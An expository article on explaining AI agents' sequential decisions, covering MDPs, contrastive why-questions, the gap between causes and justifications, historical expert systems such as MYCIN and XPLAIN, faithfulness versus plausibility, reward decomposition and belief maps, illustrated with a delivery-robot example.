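# Explaining an AI agent's decisions from simplified or incomplete models

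## What is being asked when an AI agent is asked why

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a robot planning a route, a program solving a puzzle, or a language model operating someone's software. Many agents choose using a model, which represents the situations that can arise, what each action would lead to, and how good or bad the results would be. When a person asks such an agent "why did you do that?", the answer also comes from a model, but not always the same one. The answer may be based on the model the agent used to choose, a version of it simplified for the listener, a surrogate (a separate, simple model that imitates the agent's outputs), or the agent's own account of itself.

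Much early research in explainable AI dealt with one-off decisions, such as the label a neural network gives an image. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a series of connected choices takes more than explaining a single decision. A method borrowed from image classifiers can identify the inputs that influenced a robot's latest move, but it doesn't show how the move serves the robot's longer-term goal or how the robot expects to deal with the consequences.

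### A robot, a ramp and a lift

Suppose a delivery robot must take a parcel up one floor in as little time as possible on average. The ramp takes 5.5 minutes. The lift takes 4 minutes with probability 0.9 and 24 minutes with probability 0.1, for an average of 6 minutes. There are also stairs, but the robot cannot climb them. The robot takes the ramp.

The usual formal statement of a problem like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward), builds one out of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a dynamics function p(s′, r | s, a). That function gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and brings reward r, where the reward is a single number. People who work on planning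 tend to count costs instead, and the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that flipping the sign turns either formulation into the other. So the robot's reward can be minus the number of minutes, and its whole problem fits in three lines:

- p(upstairs, −5.5 | downstairs, ramp) = 1
- p(upstairs, −4 | downstairs, lift) = 0.9
- p(upstairs, −24 | downstairs, lift) = 0.1

A step in an MDP need not last any fixed time, so a whole ride counts as one action.

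A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state (or, in the general definition, a probability to each action). A value is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, or from an action in that state. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of action a in state s is then

q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

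where the sum runs over every possible next state and reward, and v(s′) is the value of the next state under the policy the agent follows from there. The robot's job ends upstairs, so v(upstairs) is 0, and with a single step there is nothing to discount. The lift comes to 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−24) = −6.0 and the ramp to −5.5. The best policy takes the ramp, by half a minute.

In most real problems v(s′) is not zero and may account for most of an action's value. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an office robot that collects empty cans and whose battery level is either high or low. Searching on a low battery finds more cans than waiting does, but it may drain the battery, and a rescue carries a penalty equal to the reward for three cans. Whether the robot should search, wait or recharge depends on how each choice affects later ones. An honest answer to "why did you go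 back to the charger?" therefore has to mention cans that the robot has not collected yet.

A state is "Markov" if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. If the lift is slow mainly after lunch and the robot's state leaves out the time of day, the state is not Markov. Agents often lack a Markov state. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the MDP as a special case of the partially observable MDP, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent gets only partial or noisy observations of it. An agent in a maze may see a door but be unable to tell which of several doors it is. The agent usually does not know the true transition function either. It works from its own internal state, which can be wrong.

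### What a decision model looks like

The decision model is the representation of states, actions, consequences and values that the agent actually uses when it chooses. Sometimes a person wrote it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes an indoor robot much like the one above. Its designers supply a map, the density of obstacles along each stretch, and the type of area (public, semi-private or private) at each location. Cost is a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, and the weights represent somebody's preferences. The method requires the designers to name every term in ordinary language, which makes the robot's decisions comparatively easy to explain.

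Other agents learn their models. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. Its notation distinguishes the environment's hidden state from the learned internal state that represents it. It also excludes policy and reward from the world model, which is therefore only part of a decision model because it predicts consequences without ranking them. The learned states are mostly latent, meaning that they are strings of unlabelled numbers produced by training. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models, and adds that even a policy can be regarded as containing a model implicitly.

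An implicit model makes an agent's decisions hard to explain. A "model-free" agent learns what to do without a separate component for predicting consequences, so there is no obvious place to look for its reasons, but something like a model can still form across its network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines such an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's internal representations of box movements looked like plans, which it seemed to form by searching through options and evaluating them. It formed them even on levels where the researchers had added extra boxes or left out the agent itself.

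*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and it gives an algorithm for recovering an approximation of that model from the policy. The error shrinks as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is worse. These theorems establish that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it in that form when it chooses, which is what would make it a decision model. The Sokoban work comes closer to showing such use, for one small domain.

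### Fact and foil

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a large literature in philosophy and psychology to argue that why-questions are contrastive questions. People ask why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), where Q is typically what they had expected. On this view, someone who asks an agent "Why did you take the ramp?" wants to know why it did that rather than something else. The asker often leaves the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might ask why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, opening the window, or letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut. It doesn't work if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is just as much a reason to do that.

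Knowing the foil shortens the explanation. A full explanation of why the agent took the ramp would have to include the parcel, the map, the charged battery and much else. Those factors would have been the same for the lift, so the answer to "why the ramp rather than the lift?" can omit them. It needs only the difference in travel time. The lift saves 1.5 minutes nine times in ten and loses 18.5 minutes one time in ten, which averages to 1.35 minutes gained against 1.85 lost per trip. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) argues that much of explainable AI accepts contrastive questions but answers with two complete explanations, one of the fact and one of the foil, when the person wanted the difference between them. It also separates "rather than" questions from "but" questions, which compare two things that both happened, such as taking the ramp today but the lift yesterday.

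Miller distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome, from the kind of counterfactual that people use to test causes. To test a cause, people suppose that something upstream had been different and ask whether the outcome would have changed too. For instance, if the chance of a slow ride were below 7.5 per cent, the lift would average under 5.5 minutes and the robot would take it.

There is some evidence that supplying the foil helps. The robot in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues uses a template to explain how much another route would improve some measures and worsen others, and that the gain is not worth the loss. The researchers gave 99 participants a price list for time, collisions and intrusiveness, and asked whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Everybody saw the route and its estimated figures. About half also saw the contrastive explanation, with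 one to three alternative routes, and their odds of judging correctly were 3.8 times as high. The task tested whether people could recognise a route that suited them, not whether they understood how the robot chose it. Still, many people who saw figures for only the chosen route were evidently unsure what the alternatives were.

According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think that not all why-questions are contrastive. In their view, people ask some of them simply to learn the causal chain behind a fact, usually out of curiosity, and tend to ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. It is also unclear how much people want to ask robots "why". Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, had 100 people watch short videos of household robots, or read reports of the robots' chores, and write down what they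 would ask. Of the 1,893 questions, 9.8 per cent were why-questions, and 28 per cent of those named an alternative. Among twelve categories, participants rated why-questions second lowest in importance and questions about how the robot would handle difficulties highest.

That is a fair warning to a field that has put so much effort into "why" questions. But the videos came from public robot demonstrations, which probably contained few surprises, and surprise seems to prompt people to ask why. "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" is also a question about what the robot's model predicts.

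### The world, the decision model and the explanatory model

An answer to "why not the lift?" involves the actual lift, the decision model's figures for it, and what the listener hears about it. What the listener hears is part of the explanatory model, which is the model that someone shows or describes to them. The three may not agree.

A decision model is incomplete if it lacks something that affects which choice is best. If somebody has spilt oil on the ramp and the robot's model has no variable for spills, the robot will still choose the ramp, and it can report its figures with perfect accuracy. Baier and colleagues list discrepancies between an agent's world model and reality among the things that may need explaining, and they treat it as an open question how an agent should account for events its model did not capture. The definition covers only omissions relevant to the choice, because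 every model leaves out nearly everything. A delivery robot loses nothing by ignoring the colour of the lift doors, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* does not require a world model to capture every aspect of the environment.

An explanatory model is simplified if it drops or distorts something that the decision model contains. The explanation "ramp 5.5 minutes, lift 6" leaves out the 24-minute ride, although the robot's calculation includes it and the robot would otherwise have chosen the lift. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, describe this kind of abstraction as especially useful when the real model is too complex for the person asking. Whether it is too complex depends on the listener's model, meaning what that person already believes about the robot and its task.

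"Incomplete", then, refers to a gap between the world and the decision model, and "simplified" to a gap between the decision model and the explanatory model. A robot with an incomplete model can explain itself without simplifying anything, and a robot with an excellent model can give a heavily simplified answer. When an explanation does not mention oil, or a 24-minute ride, the visitor cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the robot's model lacked the information or the explanation left it out. Fixing the model means changing how the robot decides, while fixing the explanation changes only what people hear.

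### Why not the lift, and why not the stairs

Chakraborti and colleagues allow two ways of answering "why not this other plan?" The explainer can show that the foil does not solve the problem at all, or that it does but is no better than the plan the agent chose. The lift would get the parcel upstairs. The stairs would not. So the two questions call for different kinds of answer, and each has several candidates. For the lift:

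- The lift takes 6.0 minutes on average and the ramp takes 5.5.
- One lift ride in ten takes 24 minutes.
- The lift is slower.
- The lift might make the delivery late.
- This robot uses a ramp whenever there is one.

Any of these answers could be plausible, in that it could satisfy somebody, but it is faithful only if the factors it gives are the ones that produced the choice.

Possible answers about the stairs include "the robot cannot climb stairs", "the stairs are not among the actions in its model" and "the penalty for taking the stairs is too high". Which of these the decision model can supply depends on how its designer wrote it. The obvious way to exclude the stairs is to leave them out of the action set, which does not record why an action is missing. The can-collecting robot is able to recharge when its battery is high, but its designers left out that option because they thought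 it would always be foolish. A designer could instead keep the stairs in the model and give them an infinitely bad value, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* does for a golfer who tries to putt out of a sand trap. The robot would behave exactly as before, but its model would now contain a penalty for the stairs.

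## Reasons that produced an action and reasons that support it

Suppose the delivery robot's designer did leave the stairs out of its action set. A visitor asks why the robot never takes the stairs, and an engineer correctly replies that it can't climb them. That is a good reason for the robot to avoid the stairs, but it plays no part in the robot's computation, and the robot would still avoid them if someone gave it legs that could climb.

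"Why did you do that?" can have at least three kinds of answer. The cause of an action is whatever in the system produced it. The justification is what makes the action a good one, given the facts and the goal. A rationale is what a person might say after doing the same thing in the agent's place. When the robot takes the ramp, the cause is its comparison of the average times, 5.5 minutes for the ramp and 6.0 for the lift. The justification is that the ramp really is quicker on average and the robot's job is to be quick. For a rationale, a human courier who took the ramp might say, "I didn't want to get stuck waiting for the lift."

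The courier's remark leads to different predictions from the robot's arithmetic, even though it sounds like a friendlier version of it. If an engineer cuts the slow lift rides from 24 minutes to 18, the lift's average falls to 5.4 minutes and the robot switches to the lift. A courier who hates getting stuck would probably stay on the ramp, because one ride in ten still takes 18 minutes. Anyone who accepted the rationale as the robot's reason would wrongly expect the robot to stay on the ramp too.

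### Good actions for irrelevant reasons

A second robot takes whichever route comes first in its map file, without comparing times, and somebody happened to enter the ramp first. In this building it behaves exactly like the first robot, and "the ramp is quicker on average" justifies its choice just as well. But it chose the ramp because of the order of the file, which has nothing to do with deliveries, so it will keep using the ramp even when the lift improves.

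A cause can also lose its justification, as the first robot's comparison does when there is oil on the ramp.

Philosophers have long discussed the same gap in people. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason. A courier may know that the ramp is quicker but take it because a friend works beside it. According to Davidson, a person acts on a reason they have when that reason causes the action.

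Davidson later added that a reason must cause the action in the right way. A climber wants to rid himself of the weight of another man on the rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so badly that he loses his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. Something similar could happen to a robot if it took so long to compare routes that a timer sent it down a default route, which happened to be the ramp.

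An explanation can still leave out some causes. Miller found in the research on human explanation that people rarely expect to be given the complete cause, and that they usually select one or two causes, with some bias. But the causes an explanation gives should at least be among those that produced the action.

### MYCIN could show its rules but not defend them

AI researchers ran into this problem with expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism responsible, to the if-then rules that could achieve it, and then to the facts those rules needed. If it could not infer a fact, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

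The doctor could type WHY in response. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY brings up a rule for deciding whether the patient is immunosuppressed. Further WHYs lead to a rule about whether the patient has received steroids, and then to one that treats steroids as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria in certain cases of meningitis.

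These answers gave real causes, because MYCIN was asking its question to apply those rules. The facility had developed from a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, describes a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would give doctors a partial justification for the question.

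It was only partial because the rules came without their reasons. One rule bars MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but neither fact appears in the rules. MYCIN could avoid prescribing the drug without them. Clancey noticed how much was missing while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey remembers understanding every word of the tetracycline rule and still not seeing why it was correct.

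The order of MYCIN's questions raised a further difficulty. Some rules check that a patient is over 17 before considering whether the patient is an alcoholic. The rule's author chose that order so that the program wouldn't consider alcoholism in a child, but the rule doesn't record this reason. The order in which MYCIN tried different rules had no such reason. It followed the rule numbers, which were assigned as people entered the rules. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the cause could simply be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. That would explain the order without justifying it, and a student could mistake it for medical strategy.

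Clancey reports that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or explained it too slowly and tentatively to be describing steps they had consciously taken. The steps between "young child" and "no tetracycline" are the same for every patient, so doctors have little need to go through them each time. Even for human experts, then, a justification need not describe how they reached the decision.

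A justification also has no natural stopping point. Most people are satisfied to hear about tetracycline's effect on teeth, but someone could also ask how the drug binds to bone, and then about the chemistry of the binding. By 1993 Clancey no longer thought of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, because changing circumstances allow any number of arguments for or against the rule. He preferred to record what had been wrong with the previous version of the model. The tetracycline rule still has a better justification than the rule numbers do, but what counts as "the" justification of a rule is less definite than the cause of a particular question.

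### XPLAIN kept the reasons by writing the program

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared an expert system to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The people who wrote the system knew the reasons for its steps, but the system ran well without those reasons. Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so.

The test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not much larger than its useful one. When a doctor asked the old version why it requested the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but didn't explain why calcium mattered.

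XPLAIN's automatic programmer used two bodies of knowledge. The "domain model" held medical facts, for example that too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm, and that high calcium or low potassium increases the same tendency. The "domain principles" held general advice, such as lowering a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. The automatic programmer searched the domain model for conditions that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a check for each, and stored the matching facts. XPLAIN looked up those facts when a doctor later asked "why?", and could explain that the program lowers the dose because high calcium adds to a dangerous effect of digitalis.

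That answer justifies the check for calcium and also gives an indirect cause of it. The check is in the program because the medical fact was in the domain model. If someone removed the fact and ran the automatic programmer again, the check would disappear. With MYCIN, a person had made the corresponding link in their head, and it was not recorded.

The method also exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the requirements of the principle, so Swartout's team went back to the medical literature and found that it instead makes digitalis build up in the body by slowing its removal through the kidneys. The old program could have described its thyroid check accurately without anyone noticing that the reason for it was wrong.

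XPLAIN required somebody to write down the facts and principles in a form from which a machine could build the program. Swartout had rebuilt major portions of the digitalis advisor this way, but not all of it. XPLAIN could describe the hand-coded parts but could not justify them, because it had no derivation for them. Swartout also considered working back from a finished program to its principles, but expected this to require much the same knowledge and to run into ambiguity, since an ordinary program can be consistent with several accounts of why its author wrote it that way.

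### Explanations from a second body of knowledge

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, were less concerned with preserving the original derivation. They thought existing explanations, which were little more than traces of the program's steps, suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They instead treated explanation as a separate problem, with its own process for solving it.

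*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) calls the path the system followed its "line of reasoning" and the path presented to the user the "line of explanation". The explainer starts from some elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, and it may use knowledge that the original system did not use. If the system's strategy is too complicated for the user, the explainer can substitute an easier one. Wick points out that human experts do something similar. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest, partly from textbook knowledge. Wick suggests that this freedom may help make their explanations good.

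Reconstructing an explanation separately from the planner's reasoning loosens its connection with what caused the decision. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, ask whether such an explanation deceives the user. Their tool explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe, and it ignored the planner's steps entirely. If a user asked why a cutting tool had an insert of size 15, it searched the stored knowledge for a recommendation that fitted the case, and could then name the textbook it came from. If the user suggested an alternative, the tool collected the arguments on each side and sometimes reported that the user's choice was better, which a trace of the planner's reasoning could not have done.

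Kühn and Birk accept that developers need the real trace. They argue that an end user mainly needs to know whether the plan is any good, so the explainer's preferred solution should be judged by how close it is to the best solution rather than to the planner's. They also expect the explainer to do better than the planner, because it can examine one aspect of the plan with all the relevant knowledge, while the planner has to ignore some of that knowledge to finish.

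This is a good defence of getting a second opinion. But someone who uses the planner every week also wants to predict what it will do, and an argument the planner never used is a poor guide to that. Wick and Thompson's own program, REX, offered a compromise. According to Kühn and Birk, it could be set to follow the system's trace more or less closely, depending on the audience.

### What the Frogger players said

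In their 2018 paper *Rationalization*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues deliberately generated rationales to explain an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. The agent had learned to play Frogger, a video game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and a river.

The researchers had people explain their moves aloud as they played. In the version described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the game paused after each move so the player could give a reason. The researchers matched each remark with the move and the state of the game, then trained a neural network to produce a remark from a state and a move, much as a translation program turns one language into another. When the agent played, the network generated remarks about the agent's moves.

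In the 2018 study, participants watched three versions of the agent and ranked them by how satisfying their explanations were. They preferred the version that gave rationales to those that announced their moves or displayed numerical values. In the 2019 study, participants rated rationales on qualities such as whether they were understandable, sounded human and adequately justified the move. The generated rationales scored better than remarks picked at random from the human players. In another comparison, participants tended to prefer more detailed rationales, from a network that used the whole board, to shorter ones that focused on the frog's surroundings.

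Suppose someone replaced the agent with a program that replays a memorised list of moves and happens to produce the same game. The network would receive the same states and moves, so it would produce the same remarks, and participants would have no reason to rate them differently. But a remark about dodging a truck would be false of the new program, which doesn't detect trucks. The ratings therefore can't show whether such a remark is true of the original agent. Ehsan and colleagues did not claim that they could. They presented rationales as a way to communicate with non-experts without exposing the agent's inner workings.

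### Plausible and faithful explanations

In their 2020 paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning process). They warn researchers not to use human ratings as evidence of faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the system reached its answer. Checking an explanation against reasons that people gave for the same answer has the same flaw. Faithfulness has to be tested in other ways, such as changing the stated factor to see whether the decision changes.

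They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since almost any explanation short enough to be useful will leave something out. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one could "explain" any ordinary program by printing the computer's entire memory at every step, which would omit nothing but produce a printout almost nobody could use.

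A justification can be sound without being faithful or plausible. "The ramp is quicker on average" is a sound justification for the robot that follows its map file, but it is not a faithful account of what that robot did. It might also fail to convince a visitor who has only seen the lift arrive promptly.

Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot does something surprising, a plausible explanation that the user will understand and accept may be better than the true one, provided it fits the robot's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want an explanation of the real decision process. But they also say that users may have no way to tell which kind of explanation they are getting. A user may then rely on a merely plausible one in a situation that its designers did not expect.

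*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses "post-hoc" for explanations produced after an agent has finished learning, in contrast to policies that people can read directly. A post-hoc explanation might use the values the agent compared, or only the agent's visible behaviour, so its timing doesn't show whether it gives the reasons that produced an action or only reasons that support it.

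Even visible behaviour can support more than a guess about an agent's purposes. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that uses records of real driving to estimate how often a self-driving car takes each action and what happens next. The researchers propose purposes the car might have, such as avoiding collisions or letting pedestrians cross, and measure its "intention" to fulfil each one as the probability that it will do so from its present situation. They can then say that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid a collision, and the method can also reveal a car that ignores stop signs. But the probability depends on the road as well as on the car's choices, so a high value may mean that the car is pursuing the purpose or only that the purpose is easy to achieve from there. Montese is now working on separating the two.

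People's accounts of themselves are not a safe standard of faithfulness either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the experimenters asked whether position had mattered, nearly all of them said it had not.

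Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on general ideas about what would make someone act that way. In several of their experiments, outsiders who guessed at the participants' reasons gave much the same ones as the participants did. The Frogger players may have explained their moves from such general ideas, and language models, which learned to give reasons from human writing, may do the same. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people's explanations are often correct, but thought this happens mainly when the real cause also seems plausible.

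## What an agent can report from its decision model

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study had to guess why they had chosen as they did. An agent that chooses by comparing values doesn't have to guess, because an engineer can read those values. The delivery robot's decision model contains −5.5 for the ramp and −6.0 for the lift, so "the ramp scored higher, by half a minute" is a faithful answer to "why not the lift?" But the answer explains little. A lift that took exactly six minutes every time would also score −6.0, so the score doesn't show whether the lift's time varies.

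The robot's model contains more than these two totals, and an explanation can use the rest to show what would have to change before the robot chose differently. Let p be the probability of a slow ride. The lift's average time is then

4(1 − p) + 24p = 4 + 20p

which is less than the ramp's 5.5 minutes when p is below 0.075. At present p is 0.1, or one ride in ten. If engineers cut slow rides to one in fourteen, the robot would switch to the lift. Other quantities have switching points of their own. With p still at 0.1, the lift wins if a slow ride takes less than 19 minutes, or if the ramp takes more than 6. All of these are facts about the model, and they hold for the building only if the robot's figures are right.

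Nobody could work out these switching points from −5.5 and −6.0 alone. Researchers have found several ways to recover what a value is based on, but most also need something else, such as a record the agent kept while learning.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

A racing agent that swerves may be heading for the goal or avoiding a crash, and a single value lumps the two together. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping them apart. Many reward functions are already sums of different types of reward. The agent can learn a separate value Q_c for each type c, and its overall value for an action is then

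Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, the explainer subtracts the second action's values from the first's, type by type. The differences are shown in a bar chart of advantages and disadvantages. When there are too many bars to read, Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce them to a "minimal sufficient explanation". It contains the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages combined, and the fewest disadvantages needed to show that none of those advantages could be left out.

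Suppose the delivery robot's owner starts penalizing it for other things besides time, all converted into minutes. Compared with the lift, the ramp gains 0.5 on time, 0.3 for not crowding passengers and 0.1 on noise, but loses 0.55 on battery use and 0.05 on wear. The losses total 0.6. The gain on time is too small to outweigh them, but the gains on time and passengers together come to 0.8, which is enough. Both gains are needed, because the loss on battery use alone exceeds the gain on time. So the robot can leave out noise and wear and report that the ramp saves time and keeps it out of people's way, which together outweigh the extra battery use.

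The separate values have to be right, which depends on how the agent learned them. One existing method trained each type of value on its own, as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that type. On a small grid containing gold, treasure and cliffs, an agent trained this way stopped directly below the treasure and kept moving into a wall until the game ended. The bars showed that the "treasure" value included treasure the agent would collect later, and the "gold" value included gold it would go and fetch. Stepping onto the treasure would end the game and forfeit the gold, so the agent put it off.

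Juozapaitis and colleagues call explanations from such values misleading. They do mislead as forecasts, since the agent stood still and collected nothing. But the agent chose its actions by adding these values up, so the bars showed the true cause of its behaviour, and the researchers used them to diagnose it.

SARSA, a standard learning rule, causes a different problem. Agents usually explore while they learn by sometimes acting at random, and SARSA's values include the results of those random moves even after the agent stops making them. The method Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, then updates every type of value as if the agent will take that action. They prove that the separate values converge on the correct ones for the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table.

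They also applied the method to a simulated lunar lander. Its designers had added "shaping" rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus for approaching the landing pad. Even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, these rewards accounted for almost all of the agent's preferences, which a designer who cares about safe landings would want to know. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later extended this way of splitting values to a broad class of agents that learn a policy and a value function together, also to help designers find faults.

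### What people made of the reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank chose what to attack at each of 14 points. They predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. A saliency map highlights the parts of the scene that most affect the agent's values. The researchers made the maps by altering one object at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and measuring how much each value changed.

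At the end, participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). The bars also required more mental effort.

At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best, apparently because those without explanations relied on simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". However, people who had seen the bars were better at predicting that the agent would ignore enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even though none of the six reward types concerned tanks.

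This agent had learned with SARSA, so its values still reflected the random attacks on friends it had made while exploring. As a result, its bars showed large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed that something was wrong, and all eight had seen the bars. The rest could have mistaken an accurate display of the agent's values for a sensible forecast.

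*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared reward decomposition with summaries of how an agent behaves at decisive moments. Decomposition was generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities, though the summaries helped when the agent's preferences differed only slightly. Such tests are uncommon. Saulières surveyed 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning and found user studies in only 55.

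### One value, two futures

Reward bars show what kinds of reward an agent expects, but not the events that it expects to bring them. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover those events from values after training. Their proof uses a small decision problem with two steps:

- From the start, going up leads to an upper state and going down leads to a lower state. Neither move earns a reward.
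- From the upper state, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1.
- From the lower state, going up earns 1 and going down earns 2.

The four end rewards, from top to bottom, are 2, 1, 1 and 2. With no discounting, an agent that has learned the problem perfectly gives the start a value of 2. The value is the same whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice, so an observer who sees only that number cannot tell which future the agent expects. Yau and colleagues state their theorem for any MDP with more than one optimal policy, and conclude that the agent has to record its expected future while it learns.

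The proof supports a weaker claim, because it assumes that the observer has only a value to go on. Someone with the agent's full table of values and the rules of the problem would see that, in the upper state, going up is worth 2 and going down is worth 1. So if the agent goes up first, it will go up again. Only the tie at the start remains unresolved, and if the agent breaks ties at random, it has no settled plan to discover. When a problem has just one optimal policy, an observer with the table and the rules can work out everything the agent will do.

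The ambiguity can also arise without ties between policies. A lift that always takes 6 minutes and one that takes either 4 or 24 have the same value, and the robot strictly prefers the ramp to both. Knowing the real rules also has limited use, because it shows only what will happen to the agent, which may differ from what its training led it to expect.

### Belief maps

The record that Yau and colleagues propose is a "belief map". For each action a in each state s, the map H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to pass through every combination of state and action from then on, with later visits discounted. The agent builds it during Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts a value a little after each move:

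Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest value there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. At the same moment the agent updates its map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

where 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second rule is the first with visits in place of rewards.

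Now let R be a table of the reward for every combination of state x and action b. The map is consistent with the values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward, and adding up the results, gives the value:

Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b) = Q(s, a)

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that if H and Q both start at zero, they stay consistent after every update, meaning that multiplying H by R gives Q. This holds at the start because both are zero. If it holds before an update, multiplying each term in the update rule for H by R turns 1(s, a) into the reward r, H(s′, a*) into Q(s′, a*), and H(s, a) into Q(s, a). The result is the update rule for Q, so the equality also holds after the update.

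In the two-step problem, the map for going up at the start contains one visit to "start, up", worth 0, and one to "upper state, up", worth 2. Going down has the same total value, 2, but its map contains "start, down" and "lower state, down" instead.

The researchers tried the method on simplified blackjack, in which a player takes cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks"), aiming for a high total without exceeding 21 ("going bust"). The proof requires each state and action to have a fixed reward, so they added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. After 500,000 games, the map for an agent holding 10 against a dealer's 7 showed it hitting until it reached a high total. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

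Another agent learned from a small, fixed set of past play. When it held 7 against a dealer's 5, its map for hitting overstated the chance of going bust, which explained why it tended to stick too early. Simulating its future games would not have revealed this error, because the simulation would have used the real odds.

Like XPLAIN's record of how it wrote a program, a belief map preserves reasons that would otherwise be lost. The agent uses the value rather than the map to choose, but the map accounts for all of that value.

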